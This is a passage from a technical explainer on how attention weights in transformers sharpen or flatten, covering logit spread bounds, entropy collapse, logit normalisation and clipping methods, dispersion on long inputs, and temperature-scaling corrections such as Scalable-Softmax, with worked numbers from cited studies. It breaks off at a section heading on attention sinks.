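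In an earlier comparison, unscaled dot products did about as well as additive attention, which computes each score with a small neural network, when d was small, but did worse when d was large. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that vanishing gradients caused the difference and introduced the scaling factor to counteract them. *Alternatives to the Scaled Dot Product for Attention* (2023) proposes dividing by the sum of the key lengths instead. In many simulations with artificial queries and keys, this avoided the flat regions of the softmax more effectively.

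### Larger weights act as a lower temperature

Multiplying a head's query matrix by 2 doubles its logits, which has the same effect on the attention weights as halving the temperature. Doubling both the query and key matrices multiplies the logits by 4, while doubling one and halving the other leaves them unchanged. Standard attention fixes the temperature at 1, but training can still set an effective temperature for each head by changing the scale of these matrices.

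Veličković and colleagues derive a limit on the logit spread from this. The largest singular value of a matrix is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Let σ_Q and σ_K be these values for the query and key matrices, y the input vector at the query position, and xⱼ the input vectors at the positions it attends to. The query is then at most σ_Q|y| long and each key at most σ_K|xⱼ|. Since the cosine lies between −1 and 1, no logit can be further from zero than the product of these lengths divided by √d, and the highest and lowest logits can differ by at most twice that:

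spread ≤ 2 σ_Q σ_K |y| maxⱼ |xⱼ| / √d

Layer normalisation rescales each vector from the residual stream to a roughly standard length, usually just before the head computes queries and keys. The lengths of y and xⱼ then hardly vary, so the limit can rise only if the singular values do. A head therefore needs large singular values to be sharp over a long row, but it can still be flat with them, for example if all its keys are identical.

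Veličković and colleagues checked the inequality on a one-head model trained to find the largest item in a set. Over ten training runs, the logit spread stayed below the bound, and both rose during training despite a penalty on large weights. Such growth moves a head towards saturated attention, its zero-temperature limit.

### How wide are the spreads in trained models?

Veličković and colleagues also measured spreads in two of Google's open Gemma models, on about 4,000 tokens of Python code. Across the heads of Gemma 2B, the spread averaged 5.69 ± 2.05 and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. Gemma 7B had nearly the same average, 5.82 ± 2.61, but a much wider range, from 0.09 to 32.74. These are spreads of the logits that enter the softmax, so they need no further division by √d.

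A spread limits the largest weight in a row. The most favourable case for the top token is that all others tie at the bottom, which is the row with one leader from the first section, with the gap g equal to the spread. With 4,000 tokens the formula gives these maximum weights:

| Spread | Where it occurs | Largest possible weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | lowest, Gemma 7B | 0.03% |
| 2.28 | lowest, Gemma 2B | 0.24% |
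| 5.69 | average, Gemma 2B | 6.9% |
| 5.82 | average, Gemma 7B | 7.8% |
| 7.74 | Gemma 2B average plus 2.05 | 36% |
| 14.78 | highest, Gemma 2B | 99.8% |
| 32.74 | highest, Gemma 7B | practically 100% |

At the average spread, no token can get more than about 7% or 8% of the weight, so near-hard lookup is impossible, but a token can get almost any weight at the top of the Gemma 2B range.

Sparse attention needs much less spread than lookup does. If 256 of the 4,000 tokens tied at the top and the rest tied at the bottom, a spread of 5.69 would give the 256 about 95% of the weight. Deshmukh and colleagues found this share in a Llama model with rows of 2,300 tokens, for which a spread of 5.0 would be enough, so their result is compatible with heads that never come close to selecting a single token.

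### Is there room for a large attention sink?

In a row of 4,000 tokens, a sink with 70% of the weight requires a spread of at least 9.1, well above the Gemma averages. Yet Papamichalis and Ruane found average sink masses of 0.84 and 0.86 in two Llama models. The models may behave differently, but row length explains much of the apparent conflict. Papamichalis and Ruane cut their rows to 64 tokens, where a sink mass of 0.84 requires a spread of only 5.8.

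Averaging accounts for a second part of the conflict. In a row of 4,000 tokens, a head with a spread of 1 can give any one token at most 0.07% of the weight, while a head with a spread of 11 can give it at most 94%. The average of these two limits is 47%, but the formula gives a limit of 9% for the heads' average spread of 6. The 7% limit for Gemma 2B likewise applies to a row with a spread of 5.69 and is not the average limit across its heads.

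The same problem can arise within a head. Each head has about 4,000 rows for this input, and Veličković and colleagues don't state how they combined the rows' spreads into one figure. If they averaged the spreads, some rows could be far sharper than the head's figure suggests, and the short early rows would lower the average (the first row has one token and a spread of 0). If they took the largest spread, the limits in the table would apply to every full-length row, and only heads near the top of the Gemma 2B range could have a strong sink. The published figures fit either method, so they cannot show that most Gemma heads are flat.

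Park and Park (2026), in *Photonic Exponential Approximation via Cascaded TFLN Microring Resonators toward Softmax*, measured the spreads of single rows in much smaller models to design an optical chip that computes the softmax. They ran GPT-2 and its smaller version DistilGPT2 on literary texts, with rows of up to 128 tokens. The 95th percentile of the spread was between 22 and 25, depending on the model and text, and the 99th percentile was between 41 and 69.

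These wide rows are not necessarily sharp, because a single token with a very low logit can widen the spread. Park and Park therefore measured the spread again using only the highest-weighted tokens that together hold 99.9% of a row's weight. The median fell to about 7, and 99% of rows stayed below 9.7. The cutoff itself explains part of this narrowness. The last token to enter the set must have at least 1/127 of the remaining 0.1%, so the restricted spread in a row of 128 tokens cannot exceed about 11.8, however extreme the logits are.

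### Why sharpening slows itself down

Gradient descent changes a logit in proportion to how much the change would reduce the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. This depends on how strongly the attention weight responds to the logit. For a token with weight a, at temperature 1, the slope of the weight with respect to the token's own logit is

da/ds = a(1 − a)

The slope is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9, and about 0.01 at 0.99. *LASER* (2024) uses a row of two tokens to derive the gradients of attention before extending them to longer rows. In that case the head's output is a v₁ + (1 − a) v₂, and the gradient of the loss L with respect to the first logit is

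∂L/∂s₁ = a(1 − a) G · (v₁ − v₂)

where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output. Even if the output is still wrong and the two values differ greatly, little of the correction reaches the logit once a is near 1.

With two tokens, raising a weight from 0.9 to 0.99 requires widening the logit gap by 2.4, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 requires another 2.3. The softmax slope, the change in weight per unit of logit gap, is about a tenth as large during the second increase. If the rest of the gradient stays the same, plain gradient descent on the logits needs about ten times as many steps for the second increase.

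The slope is also small at low weights, since a(1 − a) is about 0.01 when a is 0.01. A head that gives nearly all its weight to the wrong token therefore receives little correction. Dividing by √d is meant to counteract this. In the earlier two-token example, a logit difference of 8 gives a slope of 0.0003. Scaling reduces the difference to 1, which raises the slope to 0.20.

Veličković and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why trained spreads stay moderate. Once the softmax is sharp, almost no gradient remains to lower the irrelevant tokens' scores further, and noise in the training data may keep the weights from growing without limit. They did not test either explanation.

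However, the slope never reaches zero, and no finite logit gives a weight of exactly 0 or 1. If the loss keeps falling as an unwanted weight approaches 0, the logits can keep growing. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) addresses this with a clipped softmax, which stretches the weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then clips them to that range. Small enough weights become exactly 0 at finite logits, and because clipped weights pass on no gradient, they stop driving the logits to grow.

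Modern optimisers also reduce how much small gradients slow a head's sharpening. Adam, long the standard choice, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a small but consistent gradient can still produce a full-sized step. Muon, which is newer, makes the update to a weight matrix roughly equal in size in all directions, largely independently of the gradient's size. All rows of a head's attention matrix also share the same query and key matrices, so updates from rows that are not yet sharp can keep enlarging the logits of rows that are.

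### When attention entropy collapses

In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) tracked attention entropy in models for images, speech and text. Low entropy repeatedly coincided with unstable training, in which the loss oscillates or diverges. When they doubled the default learning rate of a carefully tuned image classifier, its attention entropy fell to nearly zero and training diverged.

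To test for cause and effect, they cut the temperature of every head in an image classifier from 1 to 0.1, which multiplies all logits by ten. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, entropy fell to nearly zero and training became unstable. At epoch 50, the same cut lowered entropy less, and the model recovered, though with lower accuracy than an untouched one. Sudden sharpening can therefore destabilise training, depending on when it happens.

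Zhai and colleagues associate the collapse with large gradients, which are compatible with the vanishing slope a(1 − a). At temperature T the slope is a(1 − a)/T, so a row in which two tokens nearly tie has a slope of about 2.5 at T = 0.1, ten times its value at T = 1. At low temperature, most rows barely respond to a change in the weights, but a few respond so strongly that a small update can switch which token they select.

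They also prove a lower bound on attention entropy in terms of the largest singular value of the combined query-key matrix. The bound equals the entropy of a row with one leader and n − 1 other tokens that trail it by the same gap g:

H ≥ ln(1 + (n − 1)e⁻ᵍ) + (n − 1)g e⁻ᵍ / (1 + (n − 1)e⁻ᵍ)

g grows in proportion to that singular value. For 4,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is 8.29, and the lowest possible entropy is 8.15 at g = 5, 1.70 at g = 10 and 0.02 at g = 15. A moderate increase in the weights is therefore enough to turn a head that must attend almost uniformly into one that can put nearly all its attention on a single token.

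Their remedy, σReparam, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiplies it by a single trainable number, which separates the matrix's overall scale from its direction. In a test of eight training settings for an image classifier, all eight converged with σReparam, at an average accuracy of 81.4%, while only the default setting converged without it. Since σReparam changed all the linear layers and not just the query and key matrices, the test cannot show that attention entropy alone accounts for the improvement.

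### Normalising, capping and clipping the logits

Query-key normalisation, or QK norm, rescales every query and key to a standard length before the dot product. If that length is √d, the logit is √d cos θ, which cannot exceed 8 for a 64-dimensional head. If one of 4,000 keys points the same way as the query and all the others are perpendicular to it, the logit gap is 8 and the matching token gets 43% of the weight. In practice the normalisation usually includes trainable scale factors, so a head can exceed this limit after training.

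Google's Gemma 3 (2025) normalises queries and keys, and *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) follows Gemma 3's design in small experimental models. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using the same normalisation for stability in a 688-billion-parameter model from a South Korean government project.

Logit soft-capping replaces each logit s with c tanh(s/c), which always lies between −c and c, without changing the vectors. Google's Gemma 2 (2024) uses it. With c = 30, a logit of 10 becomes 9.6, while logits of 60 and 100 become 28.9 and 29.9. The gap between the two larger logits shrinks from 40 to 1, so softmax over just those two gives weights of 0.27 and 0.73 instead of nearly 0 and 1.

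QK-Clip instead shrinks the query and key matrices themselves. Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, introduced it for an open model with one trillion parameters, and combined it with Muon under the name MuonClip. After each update, the procedure compares the largest logit of the step with a threshold t and computes

η = min(t / largest logit, 1)

It then multiplies the query and key matrices by factors whose product is η, for instance √η each. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a commentary on the technical report, explains that the method does this for each head separately to disturb the model as little as possible. Kimi K2 uses a threshold of 100, so a largest logit of 400 gives η = 1/4. All the head's logits shrink to a quarter of their size, and a gap of 8 becomes 2, as if the temperature had risen from 1 to 4.

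Kimi's announcement of its K2 model states that exploding logits occurred more often with Muon than with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and that soft-capping and QK norm were inadequate. According to the commentary, soft-capping fails because the dot products can grow excessively before the cap applies. Kimi K2, like DeepSeek-V3, uses multi-head latent attention, which stores keys in compressed form to save memory. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (Anson and Aitchison, 2025) explains that QK norm would require the full keys at every step of text generation, which this design avoids computing.

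Kimi reports that the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. One run cannot establish how much the clipping contributed to this, but others have adopted the method. *Motif 3* (2026) describes an open model that uses QK-Clip to limit logit growth under Muon, and *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) lists support for MuonClip in Nvidia's training software.

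Soft-capping did work in a smaller test. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) studies runs in low numerical precision that collapse without intervention. Its monitor triggered a remedy once a logit measure exceeded 30, by which time the measure had reached between 89.5 and 440. QK-Clip with a bound of 30 then restored all four runs, with a final loss within 0.007 of runs with QK norm. Soft caps of 30 and 8 also restored all four. Kimi K2's scale is far greater, so this result doesn't refute the experience with that model.

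A large logit can be harmless. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a largest logit of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished open model from Alibaba, and 26 to 28 heads with logits above 100. These heads attend to a sink, and their large logits come from bias terms, which are constant vectors added to the queries and keys. The singular-value limit above leaves these terms out. During further training the largest logit stayed within 1% of its original value, so there was no runaway growth to stop. A fixed threshold of 100 would have divided all logits in the most extreme head by about 48. The paper's MuonClip runs therefore used a separate threshold for each head, set 10% above the largest logit that head showed in the first ten steps.

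The size of the logits may also matter less than how fast they change during training. Anson and Aitchison point out that a small change in a key alters the logit in proportion to the length of the query, and a small change in a query alters it in proportion to the length of the key. The same learning rate therefore causes larger jumps in the logits as these vectors grow. Their method, QuacK, lowers the learning rate of each query matrix as the matching key matrix grows, and vice versa, without limiting the logits.

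They compared the remedies in models of about one billion parameters, trained with Muon at three learning rates. All the methods performed about equally well at the lowest rate. At the highest, which was a hundred times greater, QK-Clip failed to prevent instability at thresholds of both 30 and 100, while QK norm and QuacK remained stable. QK norm gave the lowest loss with standard attention, and QuacK did best with latent attention, where QK norm is impractical.

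*Musec* (2026) also reports that, on a different small model, MuonClip diverged at the highest learning rate tested, as Muon did without clipping. Neither result contradicts Kimi K2's smooth training, because a method can fail at extreme learning rates and still work at the rates developers choose. Anson and Aitchison's runs were also short (5,000 steps, or about one billion tokens each) and used one architecture and one dataset.

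## Does a sharp head stay sharp on longer inputs?

A head can lose its sharpness on longer inputs without any change to its parameters, because every added token adds a positive term to the softmax's denominator. Veličković and colleagues prove that this must eventually flatten every head in a standard transformer that attends to the whole text, but the proof doesn't show that it happens at the lengths people use. Whether it does depends on how close the added tokens' logits are to the highest logit, and the proposed remedies make different assumptions about that gap.

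### Why bounded logits force the weights down

Suppose that all logits in a row lie between two fixed numbers m and M, however long the row gets, and let δ = M − m. For any token k, the numerator of the softmax is at most exp(M/T). Each of the n terms in the denominator is at least exp(m/T), so the whole denominator is at least n exp(m/T). Dividing gives

wₖ ≤ exp(M/T) / (n exp(m/T)) = (1/n) exp(δ/T)

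Swapping M and m gives a bound from below:

wₖ ≥ (1/n) exp(−δ/T)

Since δ and T stay fixed as n grows, every weight lies between two constants times 1/n. This is the dispersion lemma.

By the lemma, a fixed number of tokens cannot keep a fixed share of the weight as the input grows, but the row need not become uniform. If half the tokens have a logit of 5 and the other half a logit of 0, each token in the first half has 148 times the weight of each token in the second, at every length. The lemma also gives a lower bound on the entropy, because entropy is never less than −ln of the largest weight. The effective number of tokens is therefore at least n/exp(δ/T) and grows in proportion to the length.

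### From one row to a whole transformer

The lemma assumes bounded logits, but the vectors that reach a deep head depend on the whole text, so it isn't obvious that a bound exists. Veličković and colleagues derive one from the finite vocabulary:

1. The input vectors come from a finite list, so they all fit inside a bounded region.
2. An MLP is a continuous function, so it maps a closed, bounded region into another one.
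3. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors. An average cannot leave the region that the averaged vectors span, however many of them there are.
4. Repeating these steps layer by layer shows that the queries and keys of every head stay within regions whose size does not depend on n. Their dot products are therefore bounded, and the lemma applies.

For any threshold ε, every weight in the row must be below ε once n exceeds exp(δ/T)/ε.

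The theorem assumes a temperature above zero, continuous layers and heads that attend to the whole text. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most current models use to represent word order, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. This doesn't change their lengths, so the logits stay bounded. ALiBi, an alternative, subtracts a penalty that grows with distance. Its logits have no lower bound, so the proof doesn't cover it. In a decoder, dispersion depends on the length of each row rather than the length of the text, so the rows of early tokens don't disperse as the text grows.

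A simple example from the paper shows how flat weights can cause wrong answers. A one-head model must identify the highest item in a set. One set contains a single high item and n − 1 copies of a low one, and another contains only copies of the low one. Once the high item's weight is too small to register in the computer's number format, the model computes the same output for both sets, so it gets at least one of them wrong. In a deeper model, the residual stream still holds the high item's information at that item's position, but no dispersed head can pass it on.

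Dispersion in one layer can also spread to the next. In a model without causal masking or a residual stream, complete dispersion in one layer gives every position the same average vector. The next layer's logits are then all equal, so that layer can only average as well. Real transformers have a residual stream that keeps the positions distinct, and later layers can widen the differences again. Veličković and colleagues therefore cannot predict from one layer's dispersion when the next layer will disperse.

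The text length at which the theorem guarantees that a head flattens depends heavily on the spread. For the Gemma spreads in the previous section, the bound guarantees that no token can hold 10% of the weight beyond about 3,000 tokens for the average spread in Gemma 2B, 26 million for the widest in that model, and 1.7 quadrillion for the widest in Gemma 7B. Those spreads come from a single file of code, but the theorem requires the largest spread that any text could produce, so the guaranteed lengths are even longer. The theorem doesn't establish whether a particular head flattens at 100,000 tokens.

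### A head trained to find the largest item

To observe dispersion directly, Veličković and colleagues trained a small model with one attention head. Each item in a set had a priority, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and one of ten classes. The model had to name the class of the item with the highest priority. It was trained on sets of 5 to 16 items and tested on sets of up to 16,384. The results below are averages over ten training runs, and guessing would score 10%. The last column shows the same trained models with a correction called adaptive temperature.

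| Items in the set | Standard softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The head concentrated its weight on the largest item at the set sizes used in training. As the sets grew, the weights became more even and accuracy fell almost to chance.

Dispersion is probably only part of the reason. Among n priorities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the two highest differ on average by 1/(n + 1), which is 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. Larger sets therefore contain more and closer competitors, and the head can easily give its highest logit to the wrong item. Isolating dispersion would require adding weak competitors while keeping the top item's logit gap constant.

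The same paper asks a language model, Gemma 2B, for the maximum of a sequence. The entropy of its first-layer heads rose as the sequence grew. This is weak evidence about sharp heads, because the first layer was the flattest in the Llama models measured earlier. The highest possible entropy, ln n, also rises with length, so even a flat head's entropy should increase somewhat.

### Why not set the temperature to zero?

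The theorem does not apply at zero temperature, where the token with the highest logit gets all the weight at any length. Training large transformers at zero temperature tends to work badly, but one could train with the softmax and switch to zero temperature afterwards. The head would then give all its weight to the wrong token whenever that token had the highest logit.

In a row of 1,000 tokens where a wrong token has a logit of 5.0, the right one has 4.9, and the rest have 0, the right token gets 10% of the attention weight at temperature 1, 44% at 0.5, 27% at 0.1, and none at zero. A moderately lower temperature therefore helps by suppressing the 998 irrelevant tokens, but a very low one also suppresses the right token. Veličković and colleagues add that the large parameter values a sharp head needs encourage overfitting, which makes a wrong token more likely to have the highest logit.

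They designed their adaptive temperature to stay in the useful middle range. They collected cases in which the right item did not have the highest logit and searched for the temperature that gave that item the most weight. They then fitted a formula that predicts this temperature from the row's entropy. The method leaves rows with an entropy of 0.5 or less unchanged and never raises the temperature above 1. For an entropy of 2, which corresponds to about 7 effective tokens, the formula gives a temperature of 0.48.

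The gains in the table are statistically significant from 64 items upwards, but the largest is only 3.9 percentage points, at 1,024 items. The formula also limits how much the method can sharpen very flat rows. At an entropy of 6, or about 400 effective tokens, the formula gives a temperature above 1, which the cap reduces to 1, so the row gets no sharpening.

Veličković and colleagues found that adding the correction to a language model only after training did not work. They tested Gemma 2B on CLRS-Text, a benchmark in which the model carries out thirty algorithms, such as sorting, on inputs written as text. The numbers in these inputs often consist of several tokens, so a head may need to attend to several tokens at once, and forcing it towards a single one is a mistake. When they also used the correction during fine-tuning, the model did better than an ordinary fine-tuned one on nearly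 all thirty algorithms. The samples were at most 2,048 tokens long, so this result is only weak evidence about much longer texts.

### Why a fixed gap calls for log n

Adaptive temperature depends on the row's entropy. A simpler family of corrections depends only on its length. For a leader whose rivals all trail by a gap g, the gap formula from the first section shows which inverse temperature β keeps its weight at w:

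βg = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w))

The second term is constant, so for long rows β has to grow in proportion to log n. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, builds this into the softmax by multiplying all logits by c ln n, where c is a trainable number for each head. The leader's weight becomes

w = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) n^(−cg))

In a long row, the second part of the denominator is close to n^(1 − cg). As n grows, it approaches 0 if g is larger than 1/c and grows without limit if g is smaller. When gaps differ within a row, the top weight approaches 1 if every other logit is more than 1/c below the highest, and it approaches 0 if every other logit is less than 1/c below it.

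With c = 0.43, the critical gap is about 2.3. A leader with a gap of 5 gets 94% of the weight among 10 tokens and more than 99.9% among 1,000, compared with 13% among 1,000 under the ordinary softmax. A leader with a gap of 2 still loses weight, from 45% among 10 tokens to 17% among 100,000, though far more slowly than under the ordinary softmax. Even with scaling by log n, a head's weights therefore change as the text grows, and the leader's weight moves towards 100% if its gap is above the critical value and towards zero if it is below.

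Nakanishi chose log n based on an experiment in which a 162-million-parameter model learned a separate multiplier for each row length from 1 to 1,024 tokens. The learned multipliers closely followed a constant plus a multiple of log n. In a longer training run, the same model ended with a training loss about 0.008 lower with Scalable-Softmax than with ordinary softmax.

The effect was much larger on long inputs. Nakanishi hid a sentence with a seven-digit number in filler text and asked for the number. The model with Scalable-Softmax retrieved it fairly reliably at up to about ten times its training length, while the standard model failed beyond short texts. At 8,000 tokens, every head in the standard model gave the number almost none of its attention weight. But the test also changed a setting of the rotary position encoding by a factor of 50 without further training, which made the standard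 model worse even on short texts. Its failure therefore reflects both dispersion and sensitivity to the changed encoding.

Switching an already trained model to Scalable-Softmax improved retrieval less than training with it from the start, and it raised the loss on short texts, probably because of the starting value of c, 0.168. This value makes the average multiplier on the attention scores match ordinary softmax over the training lengths, but in a row of 10 tokens the multiplier is only 0.39, equivalent to a temperature of 2.6. Attention in short rows therefore becomes much flatter than the model was trained for. Switching for the last 25,000 of 200,000 training steps nearly eliminated the difference in loss, but retrieval remained far below that of the model trained with Scalable-Softmax throughout.

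### Keeping nearby words in view

A multiplier that depends only on row length applies equally to the previous word and a word 50,000 tokens back. Anson, Wang and Aitchison (2025), in *Scale-invariant attention*, object that the nearest 100 tokens then lose most of their weight as the input gets longer. They want the tokens 10 to 100 positions back to receive about as much total weight as those 100 to 1,000 back, and so on. They also want the number of tokens sharing the weight within each range to grow more slowly than the range itself.

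Their method changes the logit s of a token r positions back to a·s + b, where

a² = 1 + 2 ln(1 + r/10)
b = −2 ln(1 + r/10)

The multiplier a grows like the square root of log r. For the token itself, a is 1 and b is 0, so its logit doesn't change. At a distance of 1,000, the method multiplies the logit by 3.2 and subtracts 9.2. A logit of 0 falls to −9.2, which makes the token's exponential 10,000 times smaller, but a logit of 4.2 stays the same. Distant tokens must therefore match the query very well to get much weight.

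The formulas come from assuming that the original logits are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The expected exponential of the new logit is then exp(b + a²/2), which equals a constant divided by 1 + r/10. For large r, this falls off roughly as 1/r, and the sum of 1/r from r to 10r is about ln 10, so each tenfold range has about the same expected total. Trained logits may not be independent or normal, so the property has to be checked in practice.

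Anson and colleagues trained 162-million-parameter models on texts of 4k (about 4,000) tokens and tested them on longer ones. For the retrieval test, they fine-tuned the models at 4k tokens to recall numbers hidden in text. All the models scored about 96% or 97% at that length. "Log n" in the table is the scaling that Nakanishi proposed, and p-RoPE is a version of the rotary encoding without its slowest rotations.

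| Method | Loss at 4k | Loss at 64k | Retrieval at 16k | Retrieval at 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 3.261 | 5.260 | 0% | 0% |
| p-RoPE | 3.260 | 5.735 | 25% | 0% |
| Log n with RoPE | 3.260 | 3.378 | 28% | 6% |
| Log n with p-RoPE | 3.256 | 3.317 | 96% | 94% |
| ALiBi | 3.281 | 3.270 | 2% | 0.3% |
| Scale-invariant with p-RoPE | 3.244 | 3.247 | 97% | 97% |

ALiBi has a low loss at 64k because most words are predictable from nearby text, but it can hardly retrieve anything from far away. Long-range retrieval in these models needed both sharper attention, which log n scaling provides by lowering the temperature, and a position encoding that still works at the new length. At 64k, the scaling raised retrieval from 0% to only 6% with ordinary RoPE, but from 0% to 94% with p-RoPE.

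The scale-invariant method did best overall, though its lead over log n scaling with p-RoPE was small in retrieval. It kept its advantage in loss at 304 million parameters, but these experiments do not show that the ranking holds for models with billions of parameters.

### Counting the close competitors

The two laws so far scale the inverse temperature as log n and as its square root. YaRN, a widely used method for extending a model's context, implies a third, the square of log n, because it multiplies both the queries and the keys by a factor that grows with log n. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that each law can be right for a different arrangement of the logits.

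N(g) is the number of tokens in an attention row whose logits are within a gap g of the highest, including the highest itself. The critical scale Λ is the largest value of ln N(g)/g over all g > 0. It is high if many tokens have logits fairly close to the highest, or if a few have logits very close to it.

Comparing β with Λ shows whether the leader stands out. By definition, N(g) is never more than exp(Λg). Let Z be the sum of all the weights divided by the leader's weight, so that the leader's own weight is 1/Z. When β is larger than Λ, the limit on N(g) gives

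Z = β ∫ exp(−βg) N(g) dg ≤ β / (β − Λ)

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity. The leader's weight is therefore at least 1 − Λ/β. At ten times the critical scale, it has at least 90%.

When β is smaller than Λ, a lower bound on Z comes from the gap Δ at which ln N(g)/g is largest. The exp(ΛΔ) tokens within that gap each have at least exp(−βΔ) times the leader's weight, so Z is at least exp((Λ − β)Δ). Hayase and Karakida use this bound to show that the difference between the two highest weights vanishes as β/Λ goes to zero. Their steps also imply that the two highest weights in a single row differ by at most 4 percentage points at a tenth of the critical scale.

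To keep a row between these extremes, β has to grow with length at the same rate as Λ. The three laws then follow from three ways in which competitors can be spaced:

| Logits in the row | Growth of Λ |
|---|---|
| Independent and normally distributed | √(log n) |
| All competitors trail by the same fixed gap | log n |
| All competitors trail by a gap that shrinks like 1/log n | (log n)² |

The second case leads to Scalable-Softmax. If the other n − 1 logits are all g below the highest, N jumps from 1 to n at that gap, and Λ is (ln n)/g. In the first case, the highest of n normal logits is above the average by about √(2 ln n). This lead grows slowly with n, so a smaller correction is enough.

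The same calculation explains why the max-finding task is so hard to fix with temperature. If the logits rise in proportion to the priorities, the nearest competitor trails by about 1/n, and Λ grows in proportion to n, which is faster than any power of log n.

The definition has a drawback for language. If two tokens nearly tie for the top and the rest are far behind, Λ is very high, because separating the two requires a very low temperature. But a head that splits its weight between two relevant tokens may be working correctly. At a moderate temperature, this row already has an effective number of 2, which is sharp by most measures, even though it is far below the critical scale.

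### Two models, two exponents

Hayase and Karakida tested the theory by letting β grow as (log n)^ξ and looking for the best exponent ξ. They first ran Qwen-7B-Chat, an open model trained on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, on books and scientific papers at 16,384 and 32,768 tokens. They compared perplexity across different exponents without retraining the model.

In the second test, they trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch on texts of 1,024 tokens, with a free multiplier for each row length, as in Nakanishi's experiment. They then fitted the exponent to the multipliers the model learned. In both tests, they also estimated the growth of Λ from the logits alone.

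| Test | Best exponent | Exponent of Λ from the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat, 16,384 tokens | 2.5 | 2.31 and 2.33 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, 32,768 tokens | 2.0 | 1.76 and 1.74 |
| GPT-2, 25,000 steps | 0.40 and 0.46 | 0.54 and 0.57 |
| GPT-2, 100,000 steps | 0.35 and 0.42 | 0.52 and 0.69 |

Cells with two values show one for each of two text collections. A finer search over all row lengths from 64 tokens upwards found that the best exponent for GPT-2 was 0.4 to 0.5. In all eight comparisons, the logits correctly indicate whether the best exponent is above or below 1, but the comparisons cover only two kinds of model.

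The exponents differ because the gap Δ at which the critical scale is reached shrinks faster in Qwen than in GPT-2 as the row grows. In Qwen, it shrinks roughly as the inverse cube of log n for books at 16,384 tokens, while in GPT-2 it shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of log n. A representative Qwen row of 32,768 tokens has four tokens within 0.33 of the top score, including the top token itself, which makes Λ about 4.2. A representative GPT-2 row of 1,024 tokens has six within 1.09, which makes Λ about 1.6.

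In both rows, a few close rivals determine the critical scale, not the thousands of tokens far below them. The Qwen row also shows that an ordinary row can be far from a lookup, because with three rivals that close, its top token can have at most 32% of the weight at the standard temperature. Gaps are measured from the highest-scoring token, so in a head with a strong attention sink, Λ describes how well the sink stands out from the content, not how the head selects within the content.

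The two tests also measure different things. The Qwen experiment measures which correction most helps an already trained model at lengths it was not trained for, with an adjusted rotary encoding. Part of the benefit could come from compensating for distorted position information. In the GPT-2 experiment, the queries and keys were trained together with the multipliers, at lengths within the training range, so training could also adjust the gaps directly.

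Neither test covers a wide enough range of input lengths to establish a law. Between 8,192 and 32,768 tokens, log n grows by only 15%. Its square grows by 33% and the fifth root of n by 32%, so it would be hard to tell those two apart with these data. Hayase and Karakida note that the trend in Qwen's competitor counts cannot continue indefinitely, because the count at the critical gap can't fall below two.

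The GPT-2 exponent also depends on the fitting method. After 100,000 training steps on one of the text collections, it rises from 0.38 to 0.62 as the minimum row length in the fit increases from 10 to 200 tokens. Nakanishi's logarithmic fit included an added constant, which Hayase and Karakida leave out because it makes the exponent hard to determine. With the constant included, an exponent of 1 fitted best in only 3 of 28 snapshots. Hayase and Karakida also trained each configuration only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

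The evidence for the boundary is stronger than for any particular exponent. On about 45,000 Qwen rows, the median top weight was 15–20% at half the critical scale, 40–45% at the critical scale, and 62–64% at one and a half times the critical scale. So Λ marks where a row begins to concentrate, though the transition is gradual. The theory takes the logits as given and cannot yet predict how Λ will grow from a model's design or training data.

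### What a short prompt leaves open

Veličković and colleagues point out that the heads described in interpretability research appear sharp on inputs like those seen in training. A head that is sharp on a short prompt may not be sharp on a longer one, because its sharpness there also depends on the logits of the added tokens.

Suppose a head gives 90% of its weight to one token in a prompt of 100, and the other 99 share the rest equally. Their logits are then 6.8 below the top token's. Extend the prompt to 10,000 tokens and leave the original logits unchanged. If the added tokens' logits are also 6.8 below the top token's, its weight falls to 8%. If they are 12 below, its weight is still 85%. But if one added token matches the top token's logit and the others are 12 below, its weight falls to 46%.

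The content of the added text therefore matters at least as much as its length. Random filler may add only weak competitors and make a head look robust, while a real document could repeat the name or phrase that the head selects. To support a claim about long inputs, researchers need to measure the attention row at the intended length with plausible competitors in it. Reporting the logit gaps as well as the weights would let others estimate how much competition the head can withstand.

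A longer input can spread out a head's weights without changing how the tokens rank. In the first case above, the leader still has the highest weight of all 10,000 tokens, so a list of top-attended tokens would look the same as before. But 92% of the head's output now comes from the other tokens' value vectors.

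## How does the first token come to attract so much attention?

Researchers noticed the large weight on the first token when they tried to run language models on endless text. As a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and this cache grows with every token. Window attention limits the cache to the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that this works until the first tokens drop out of the cache, and then the model's predictions collapse.

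### What happens when the first tokens leave the cache?

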